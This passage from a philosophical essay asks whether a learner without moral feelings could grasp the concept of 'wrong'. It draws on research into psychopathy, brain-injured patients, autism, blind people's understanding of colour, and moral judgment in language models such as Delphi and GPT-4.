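In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) dealt with the problem of small and conflicting studies by combining 23 of them, with a total of 4,376 participants. The average correlations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment or reasoning were below 0.2, so psychopathy accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Marshall and colleagues concluded that the differences are real but subtle, and that the research does not support a pronounced moral deficit. A study the size of Cima's would detect a difference this small less than a quarter of the time, so its failure to find one is not surprising.

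*Psychopathy as moral blindness* (Larsen, 2020) discusses why the older picture was so different. Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped modern ideas of psychopathy, wrote that goodness and evil had no real meaning for his patients, who could repeat the words without realising that they did not understand them. Robert Hare, who developed the checklist, compared a person with psychopathy to a colour-blind driver who has learned that the top light means "stop". Both descriptions would fit the detached learner, but the experiments do not show that people with psychopathy are like this. A review by Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths also found little support for the claim that people with high checklist scores have no conscience.

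Larsen still thinks the comparison with blindness can be useful, because blindness has many causes and comes in degrees. No natural boundary separates poor sight from blindness, and there may be none between weak moral feeling and its absence. His account relies on Prinz's theory of moral judgment, so it explains what psychopathy would be like if that theory were right, but is not independent evidence for the theory.

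It is also doubtful how much feeling people with psychopathy lack. Larsen reports that studies have found only small differences in empathy, and that Heidi Maibom, who reviewed them, called the results mixed. People with quite different traits can also qualify as psychopathic on the checklist. An interviewer gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 traits, and many studies count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy. Only four of the traits (lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and failure to accept responsibility) are directly about missing feelings. In principle, someone could score 0 on all four and still reach 32. We may therefore learn little about people who feel no guilt at all from the average results of such a group.

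*Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) supports this worry. It examined four components of psychopathy separately and found that they were associated with moral decisions in opposing ways. A weak overall correlation could therefore hide stronger ones that partly cancel out.

### Judging for oneself and predicting what society thinks

The dispute about psychopathy often confuses two explanations for why people with the condition answer moral questions differently. They may not know what other people regard as wrong, or they may know but have different standards. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate them. Some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. Psychopathy should be related only to the personal answers if it affects only people's own standards, and equally to both kinds of answer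 if it affects only their knowledge of society. The study suggests that both explanations are partly right.

This study is more useful than most of the experiments for understanding the detached learner, because it separates predicting other people's moral judgments from making one's own. It also suggests that a person with weak moral feelings may be slightly worse at observing moral opinion. That could be because feelings help people guess what others will condemn, or because people with high psychopathy scores are less interested in what others condemn. Only the first explanation would be a problem for the learner, who by definition observes closely.

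Two other findings fit the idea that feelings help. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathy was more closely related to judgments about frightening people than to judgments about hurting them physically. Participants with higher psychopathy scores were also worse at saying how a frightening remark would make them feel (a correlation of −0.38), which statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathy and their moral judgments. People who do not easily feel afraid may not see why a threat is bad. The learner could make the same mistake if she were fearless, but she could correct it by asking people whether threats frighten them.

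The other finding, reported by Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), is that prisoners with psychopathy judged accidental harms more permissible than other prisoners did. Ordinary people excuse someone who injures another by honest mistake, but many remain uneasy because somebody was hurt. Young and colleagues suggested that the men with psychopathy reacted less strongly to the victim's injury and so found it easier to excuse the person who caused it. It is not clear that the men's judgments were mistaken. Someone who thinks only intentions matter might say their lack of feeling helped them judge fairly. But they would still be worse at predicting how their neighbours would judge such cases.

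### Kumar's view that the deficit is partial

Victor Kumar argued in *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016) that people with psychopathy have a partial capacity for moral judgment. He thought philosophers were wrong to start with a definition, because internalists then deny by definition that an unmoved person can make a moral judgment, externalists allow it, and neither side learns from the evidence. He proposed treating moral judgment as a natural kind, as a biologist might treat a species, and asking which features normally occur together in it. On his account, people who judge an act morally wrong regard it as seriously and objectively wrong, in other places too and whatever an authority says.

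Kumar's approach suits mixed evidence. A man may say that hitting is seriously wrong and would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. But he may say the same about talking in class, and not think of the victim when he explains why hitting is wrong. On Kumar's account, his judgments have some of the features that make up moral judgment, so whether they are moral judgments is a matter of degree.

Kumar's case depended partly on the moral/conventional task, and Aharoni's results weaken that case, since many people with high psychopathy scores may have no difficulty with the distinction. Group averages can also mislead. If half the men in a group had a normal capacity for moral judgment and the other half had none, the average could make it look as if they all had a partial capacity. We would need each man's answers to tell the difference.

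Even a clear result would not settle whether the detached learner could acquire the concept of wrong. A prisoner who uses the word perfectly may have felt enough pity or guilt as a boy to learn it. Another may use it badly because he paid little attention to moral talk or heard little sensible talk of that kind. The detached learner, by contrast, has no moral feelings but attends to everything her neighbours say.

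### Feelings lost in adulthood

Studying people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex is damaged in adulthood can test whether someone keeps a moral concept after losing the feelings that went with it. The most famous, known as EVR or Elliot, was a successful man in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour. His intelligence remained high, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through disastrous decisions. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) gave him problems about social situations and moral dilemmas, and he did at least as well as most people. But after listing many sensible ways of dealing with one situation, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

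Damasio and his colleagues also showed disturbing pictures to five patients with this kind of damage. Most people sweat slightly more when they see such pictures, but these patients did not when they simply looked at them. One said he knew the pictures ought to disturb him, but they no longer did. He seems to have had the belief that neo-sentimentalists require, that a feeling would be appropriate, without the feeling itself.

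Adina Roskies (2003) argued that these patients are real counterexamples to internalism, because they know what is right and make sincere moral judgments but have lost the motivation and feeling that usually come with such judgments. If she is right, people can keep using the concept of wrong without the feelings they had when they learned it.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) raised several objections. The tests asked mostly about imaginary situations, while internalism is about what a person thinks she herself ought to do, here and now. Elliot may have known what people in a story should do without ever judging what he should do himself, in which case he had no such judgment that failed to motivate him. Kennett and Fine also doubted that a missing skin response shows a lack of motivation. Finally, the patients seemed to have trouble mainly with making decisions. Elliot ruined himself,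 unlike someone who knows that cheating is wrong and cheats without a qualm.

These are strong objections to using the patients against internalism. They are weaker against the claim that the patients have kept the concept, because someone who judges unfamiliar stories sensibly is applying the word to new cases rather than repeating old verdicts. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and others tested this further by giving six patients dilemmas such as the one about the bridge. The patients answered most of them normally, but they accepted terrible acts that would save several lives more often than other people did. One such act was smothering a baby whose crying would reveal a hiding place to soldiers. In another study, nine patients with similar damage were unusually lenient about people who had tried and failed to harm somebody.

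The patients have not lost all their moral feelings, which makes their lasting competence weaker evidence against Prinz. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) had seven of them play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people, which suggests that they can still be angry about unfairness. Perhaps that anger is enough to preserve the concept. The patients do seem to show that a person can make reasonably good moral judgments with much less guilt and sympathy than usual.

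### Feelings that never developed

People injured as young children are closer to the detached learner, since they had to learn moral words after the damage. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two of them, a woman who was run over by a car at 15 months and a man who had a tumour removed at three months. Both were in their early twenties when the researchers tested them. They had grown up in stable homes with educated parents and well-behaved siblings, yet both lied and stole and showed little remorse. When Anderson's team asked them about moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about avoiding punishment, as young children often do, whereas Elliot had reasoned like a mature adult.

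This is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that people need feelings to acquire the concept of wrong but not to keep it. Lawrence Kohlberg devised the test of moral reasoning to score the reasons people give, not their verdicts. Someone who says that a man should not steal because he will go to prison scores low, even though they have correctly identified theft as wrong. So the two patients may have known very well which acts people call wrong but had no reason of their own to care, which is what we should expect of the detached learner at the start.

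Both patients had trouble with planning and reasoning, and in a gambling game neither learned to avoid packs of cards that gave large wins but larger losses. A child who cannot learn from losing money may also have trouble learning from scolding, whether or not she feels guilty.

Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) compared fewer than ten people who had brain injuries in childhood or adolescence with people injured as adults. In some simple scenarios, a person could break a moral rule or hurt somebody for his own benefit. The people injured early accepted such acts more often than healthy people did, and a group with psychopathy gave similar answers. The people injured as adults rejected these acts, as healthy people did.

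The contrast is more convincing than the two earlier cases because both groups had damage to the same region, but at different times in life. It suggests that this part of the brain matters more for learning to consider other people's interests than for continuing to consider them. Even so, someone may accept a selfish act in a scenario because she would do it herself, even if she has learned that it is wrong. To test whether she had learned what "wrong" means, researchers would have to ask her separately what she would do, what she thinks is right and what other people would say.

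If the early injuries did prevent these people from learning morality, growing up among moral speakers was not enough for them. The detached learner might still succeed where they failed, since she can notice patterns, compare reasons and learn from her mistakes. But a child who isn't upset by scolding or by other people crying has much less incentive to do any of this.

### Kennett on autism

In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), Kennett used autism to argue against Hume's followers. If people with psychopathy are not moral agents because they lack empathy, she reasoned, then autistic people who have great difficulty with empathy should not be moral agents either. Yet many of them are unusually conscientious. They want to treat others fairly, worry that they may have hurt someone, and try to work out what they should have done. Kennett concluded that moral agency requires a concern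 to act on reasons, which Kant called reverence for reason, and that people with psychopathy lack this concern. An autistic woman may need somebody to tell her that she has upset a friend, but once she knows, she takes that as a reason to behave differently.

The argument depends on whether "empathy" means working out what others feel or being moved once you know. Autistic people differ a good deal, but in general they have more difficulty with the first. Blair (1999) found that autistic children's skin responded to pictures of distressed people much as other children's did, whereas he and his colleagues had found a weaker response in men with psychopathy. An autistic man who fails to notice that his sister is sad may be very upset when he finds out. Kennett's examples therefore show that someone can be a moral agent even if she is slow to read other people's feelings, but not that she could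 be one without feelings for them.

Victoria McGeer (2008) objected that the conscientiousness Kennett describes has its own emotional source. Many autistic people have a strong need for order, and McGeer thought this could grow into a passionate concern that everyone should follow the right rules and that things should make sense. If she is right, reason is not the only thing that moves them. Kennett could answer that any concern to act on reasons involves some feeling, and that what matters is whether the person responds to the reasons. But Kennett could not then use autism to show that a wholly unfeeling person could be a moral agent.

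Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith (2008) asked whether autistic people's concern is moral or is a devotion to rules of every kind. Someone who is equally upset by theft and by a change in the bus timetable may not see what is special about theft. The available experiments suggest that autistic children do see the difference. Blair (1996) found that they distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, even if they have trouble with tests of what other people believe. Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia (2006) told autistic children a story about a child who eats his own biscuit while another child, who wants it, bursts into tears. The autistic children did not think he had done anything bad, though they did condemn a child who hit somebody, so they were not just condemning whatever makes people cry.

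Difficulty in reading minds does affect some moral judgments. In a study by Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011), autistic adults were more inclined than others to blame people for harm caused by an honest mistake. Young and colleagues found that men with psychopathy are unusually lenient about such accidents. These opposite results would be hard to explain by a lack of empathy in both groups. The autistic adults seem to have given less weight to what the person believed, and the men with psychopathy less weight to what happened to the victim.

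Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist whom Kennett discusses, learned many social rules much as the detached learner would, by watching people and remembering what happened. She sorted the rules into four groups: rules against really bad things, such as murder and stealing; rules of courtesy; rules against acts that are illegal but not very bad, such as driving a little too fast; and rules against "sins of the system", which bring severe penalties for reasons that made little sense to her. This classification is finer than the moral/conventional task requires, and she worked much of it out by observation. But Grandin cared about what she was classifying. She has spent much of her career designing equipment that frightens cattle less on their way to slaughter, and she could call a heavily punished act a sin of the system because she had her own view of how bad it was.

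## Evidence from learners who lack the relevant experience

Temple Grandin worked out many social rules by observation, but she had moral concerns of her own to start from. People blind from birth have to learn the word "yellow" without having seen any colour. John Locke thought in 1690 that no amount of explanation could make them understand it. *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) retells his example, in which a blind person who hears marigolds called yellow may start calling them yellow too, but believe that the word refers to their texture. The detached learner could make a similar mistake if she heard people call theft wrong and took them to mean that thieves get caught.

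Tests show that blind people understand visual words better than Locke would have predicted. Early educational psychologists had shared Locke's opinion. According to Bedny and colleagues (2019), they called blind people's use of these words "verbalism" because they believed the words meant nothing to the people using them. Hare diagnosed the unmoved moral speaker in a similar way.

### "Look" and "see"

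Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years of age, and gave their fullest account in the book *Language and Experience* (1985). *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) describes tests with a blind three-year-old and four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When the researchers said "Look up!", the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards the ceiling. The blind girl kept her head still and searched the air above her with her hands, as Gleitman (1990) recounts in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings*. When they told her to touch a table but not look at it, she banged or tapped it. When they said she could now look at it, she ran her hands over all its surfaces.

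She also knew that looking was different for sighted people. When asked to let her mother touch a toy, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. When asked to let her mother see the back of her trousers, she turned until her back faced her mother, whichever way she had been facing before. When the researchers asked her to stop her mother seeing an object, she hid it behind her own body. She had learned that sighted people can see from a distance, that they have to face what they see, and that solid things block their view.

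So the girl used "look" in one way for herself and in another for sighted people. The detached learner could similarly know what part guilt and anger play in her neighbours' use of "wrong", and reach her own verdicts by weighing reasons. It is harder to say whether her verdicts and theirs would be about the same thing. The girl and her mother were both finding out about objects, the girl by touch and her mother by sight. A rationalist will say that the learner and her neighbours are both finding out what is wrong, while Prinz would deny it because the learner lacks the sentiments.

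How the girl learned the words is equally relevant to the detached learner. Landau and Gleitman first guessed that her mother said "look" and "see" mainly when something was within the girl's reach. Recordings of the mother's speech did not support this. An object was near in 72 per cent of her uses of "look" and only 39 per cent of her uses of "see", compared with at least 97 per cent for "give", "put" and "hold". But the mother's sentences contained further clues. She said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", whereas nobody says "Let's put if Granny's home". The grammar of these verbs reflects the fact that people can perceive that something is the case but can give or put only things.

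The learner can use sentences in the same way. If she only lists the acts that people condemn, she may conclude that "wrong" means "illegal" or "unpopular", since most of those acts are both. But her neighbours also say "It's legal, but it's wrong" and "Everyone does it, and it's still wrong", which rules out both meanings.

Colour words gave the blind children more trouble. They knew that only physical things have colours, and said that an idea could not be green because "it's only in your head". But one child, asked why the flowers in the woods were pink, answered, "Because we name them pink!" Gleitman suggests that blind children may think colours are a matter of stipulation. Unless moral relativists are right, a learner who thought theft was wrong because people call it wrong would be making a similar mistake.

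### What blind adults know about colour

Blind people learn most of what they know about colour from conversation, whereas Smith's imaginary blind speaker used an instrument to tell colours apart. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021) describes the three experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

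In the first, participants named a common colour for familiar objects and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups thought two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, and that two books were less likely to.

The second experiment used invented objects, so that no participant could have heard of them. Participants imagined discovering a people on a remote island who had green gems that supplied power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals around the home. They then judged whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour. Blind and sighted participants again expected the colour to match for natural objects and for manufactured objects whose colour had a use. They were less confident about manufactured objects whose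 colour had no use. Blind participants had distinguished natural from manufactured objects slightly less sharply than sighted participants when the objects were familiar. This difference disappeared with the invented objects, perhaps because sighted participants could no longer rely on what they had seen.

In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. About half of each group said that objects such as stop signs have their colour by convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes them easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that even a blind person who thought polar bears were black reasoned sensibly that black fur would absorb heat and keep them warm.

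According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, concluded that conversation teaches people more about how colour works than about arbitrary facts such as the colour of marigolds. If moral learning is similar, the detached learner should do best where her neighbours' verdicts follow from purposes she can understand. She could work out for herself that they will condemn someone who poisons a well. If they also think it wrong to eat horses but not cows, she will probably have to hear it from them. Like the person who thought polar bears were black, she may sometimes have a good theory and still predict the wrong verdict.

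Blind people's knowledge has other gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that in one study blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting these foods into groups. People can therefore know a fact without noticing that it is relevant. Likewise, a learner might answer correctly whenever somebody asks her what is wrong, yet not think about wrongness when deciding what to do.

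Brain imaging also suggests that blind and sighted people may reach similar answers by different routes. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people read or heard pairs of colour words and judged how similar the colours were. Brain activity reflected these similarities in the visual cortex of sighted participants, but in regions associated with language in blind participants. This result is compatible with both sides of the dispute over whether someone must be able to see red to master the word.

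### Where the comparison with colour fails

A blind person who doubts what people tell her about colours can check it. According to *Perceptual Categories Derived from Reid's "Common Sense" Philosophy*, everyone with normal colour vision agrees that light with a wavelength of about 580 nanometres is yellow, and they all put lights of a single wavelength in the same order to within a few nanometres. *Health as a Secondary Property* explains that a mixture of red and green light can also look yellow. This happens because the mixture affects the eye's three types of colour receptor in much the same way as pure yellow light does. An engineer who knows this can build a device that announces "yellow" in both cases, and a blind person can use it as Smith's speaker used her instrument.

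The learner has no such device for wrongness, just as she had no independent way to check her moral advisers. She could try to build one that predicts her neighbours' reactions, as the engineer's device in effect predicts how things look to people with normal eyesight. But people's moral reactions differ much more than their eyesight does. She would have to set the device to match one town's reactions, and it would then repeat that town's mistakes about slavery.

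In another respect, however, the learner is better placed than a blind person, because she seldom has to rely as heavily on unexplained judgements. People often give reasons for calling an act wrong, and she can usually check the facts they mention, such as whether someone made a promise or got hurt. A blind person learning that bananas are yellow rarely hears reasons and cannot inspect the colour for herself.

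The research on blindness therefore refutes a general argument against her, that nobody can understand a word in any depth without the experience other people associate with it. It does not show that she can understand "wrong", since internalists can still say that moral judgments, unlike judgments about colour, have to motivate the person who makes them.

### Learning from nothing but text

Blind people can still touch, hear and smell things, whereas a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, may have access to the world only through writing. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 that received only text to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely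 to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, whose many colours are meant to appeal to children, and an instruction manual, which has no reason to be colourful.

The table gives the correlations between the groups' estimates, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement. The last column shows whether the groups agreed about how much more colourful one object in a pair was than the other.

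| Groups compared | Number of colours | Difference within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Text alone was evidently enough for fairly good estimates. GPT-4 appears to have agreed more with blind people than with sighted people. That would be expected if GPT-4 and blind people both depended on language, but there were only 30 pairs, so the difference could be chance. Hauptman and colleagues suspect that blind people reason from what an object is for. They leave open whether GPT-4 does the same or draws on its memory of far more text than anybody could read.

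A blind participant explained that a manual would need one colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. Sighted people often write such phrases, and GPT-4 had learned to produce them. For the same reason, a language model's sentence "Cruelty horrifies me" is poor evidence that anything horrifies the model.

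In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. Some scales covered emotion, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, and others covered the senses or the parts of the body people use to interact with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, including the emotional ones. They were less close on the sensory scales and least close on those for bodily action. Models that had also learned from images did better on scales related to vision.

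This is encouraging for the detached learner, since it suggests that people reveal more in words about how things make them feel than about how they handle those things. A system that learns only from text can place "funeral" near the unpleasant end of a scale, much as people do. But the scale measures whether the system can predict how people will rate funerals, and a person who has never grieved could predict this equally well.

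### Delphi

Guarini's small networks learned moral verdicts from a few dozen cases about Jack and Jill. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to do the same on a much larger scale with a system called Delphi. The researchers started with a language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments that ordinary people had made about everyday situations. A person who heard a hundred verdicts a day would need more than 46 years to hear that many.

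Delphi was good at adjusting its verdict when a small change to a situation called for it. Its output for "helping a friend" was "It's good", but for "helping a friend spread fake news" it was "It's bad". It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It also classified throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. Jiang and colleagues tested it on situations from the same collection that had been left out of its training, and it classified 92.8 per cent of them correctly. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 without this special training, classified 60.2 per cent correctly.

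A judgment counts as "correct" here if it matches what people think, so the score measures the ability a detached learner would need to predict moral talk. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a descriptive model for this reason. (The title of their journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), is also more cautious than the preprint's.) The result still counts against the strongest doubts about whether an outsider could follow how people use "wrong", because Delphi classified most new cases as people do without being given a definition of the word or told which features of a situation matter.

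Delphi also made characteristic mistakes. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that it struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* found that it classified becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors to its website also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and even pro-genocide answers, and the developers added a disclaimer within days.

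These failures are compatible with a score of 92.8 per cent. The test situations came from the same collection as the training data, so they were probably similar in subject and style, whereas the public asked whatever they thought might make the system fail. Similarly, the detached learner's neighbours may be satisfied with her use of "wrong" for years because they never discuss anything unusual. If a stranger then asked her about a billionaire's Christmas presents, she might not know what was relevant unless she had learned why people object to waste.

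General language models have since improved a great deal and no longer need a special collection of moral verdicts to give plausible answers. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice on dilemmas from *The New York Times*'s ethics column. The participants rated advice from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher who writes the column. But people can prefer advice for its tone as well as its reasoning, and developers train such models on which answers people prefer.

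### Relevant reasons and surface cues

A good answer may depend on the considerations that make it good, or only on words that tend to accompany good answers. Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) make this difference the central problem of *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* and propose ways to test for it. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This superficially resembles incest because it involves reproduction within a family, but nobody has sex with a relative. A system that objected to incest would be responding to the resemblance, while one that asked what it would mean for the child's grandfather to also be its biological father would be responding to something relevant.

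Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) put moral dilemmas to people and to several language models of the time. They reversed the question in some versions, so that "yes" to one meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both, and so gave opposite advice depending on the wording. The people did not show this bias. A model with this bias might say no when a woman asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and no again when she asks whether to keep quiet. Its answers would then depend on how she phrased the question, rather than on anything about the friend.

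Newer models may not behave this way, and the experiment does not show that the models ignored moral considerations. An adviser with a bias towards "no" could still pay some attention to what is at stake. The experiment is useful here because it suggests a kind of test that a detached learner could take. A learner who has only memorised which phrases go with "wrong" will fail, but if she changes her verdict when someone mentions that the friend was ill, and keeps it when someone merely rephrases the question, she is following reasons as well as most people do, whatever she feels.

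### Whether such systems have moral concepts

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a text-trained system can have moral concepts simply by capturing how people use moral words. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, defend this view with a general theory of meaning. They hold that an experience has meaning for someone when it picks out another experience, as a loud noise signifies danger to an animal or a name signifies a person. A concept consists of many such connections. The concept of fairness, for example, includes connections with impartiality, effort and reward, which a child gradually learns from other people. A language model forms similar connections between words during training.

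Pock and colleagues argue that values are products of a society's history and that people record them above all in language. If so, a model that represents the whole body of written text fairly well has already grasped morality "in concept". They regard the lack of a body as "almost required", because a body ties each of us to one point of view, while morality is the work of many people who disagree. They do not claim that models have conscious thoughts or intentions. They answer the objection that we only read meaning into a model's output by arguing that we could say the same about other people.

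Pock and colleagues are probably right that a model can represent much of what people have meant by "wrong". But the detached learner starts with something close to this. A system that reflects everybody's moral views contains the slave owner's opinions as well as the abolitionist's, and containing both is different from judging that slavery is wrong. Pock and colleagues acknowledge that models do not settle on one context as a person does. They also suggest that if a model classified helping a friend spread fake news as unobjectionable, we might treat this as a sign of a real system of values instead of an error. But for someone trying to find out what is wrong, it matters whether the answer is an error.

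Others think that no amount of text would be enough. In *Robots and the Limits of Morality*, Raffaele Rodogno (2016) argued that human moral practices rest on psychological capacities, including moral emotions, and that robots cannot be moral agents as long as they lack these capacities. On this view, a robot that sorted every act correctly would still not understand wrongness, and neither would the detached learner. This view faces the same objection as Prinz's, that people may be able to learn a concept without having the emotions that gave rise to it.

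Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral Zombies*, argues that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel anything at all. She claims that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. For a system that feels nothing, she says, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that such a system cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons. This argument does not exclude the detached learner, who has no moral feelings but can feel the pain of a burn or miss her brother, and so knows what a victim goes through even if it does not move her.

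People born without the ability to feel pain provide a partial test of Véliz's premise. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied 12 of them. When these participants watched film clips of people getting hurt, without seeing or hearing the victims react, they gave lower and more varied estimates of the pain than other people did. But they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as others. They had presumably learned much of what pain does to people by watching and listening. Véliz could answer that they had felt fear, grief and other kinds of suffering and could use these to understand pain, which a system with no experiences could not do.

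Text-trained systems are an imperfect test of whether a learner without feelings can learn what "wrong" means. People who felt guilt, pity and anger wrote the text, and their feelings influenced what they wrote. A system's success would therefore show at most that one learner can pick up the use of "wrong" without feeling, not that people without feelings could have created that use. Philosophers also disagree about whether these systems feel anything. David Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, thought it somewhat unlikely that the models of the time were conscious, but took seriously the possibility that their successors would be. If a system did have feelings, its success would not show that someone can learn the word without any. If it had none and failed, the cause might instead be that it had no body, no childhood and no neighbours to hold it to account.
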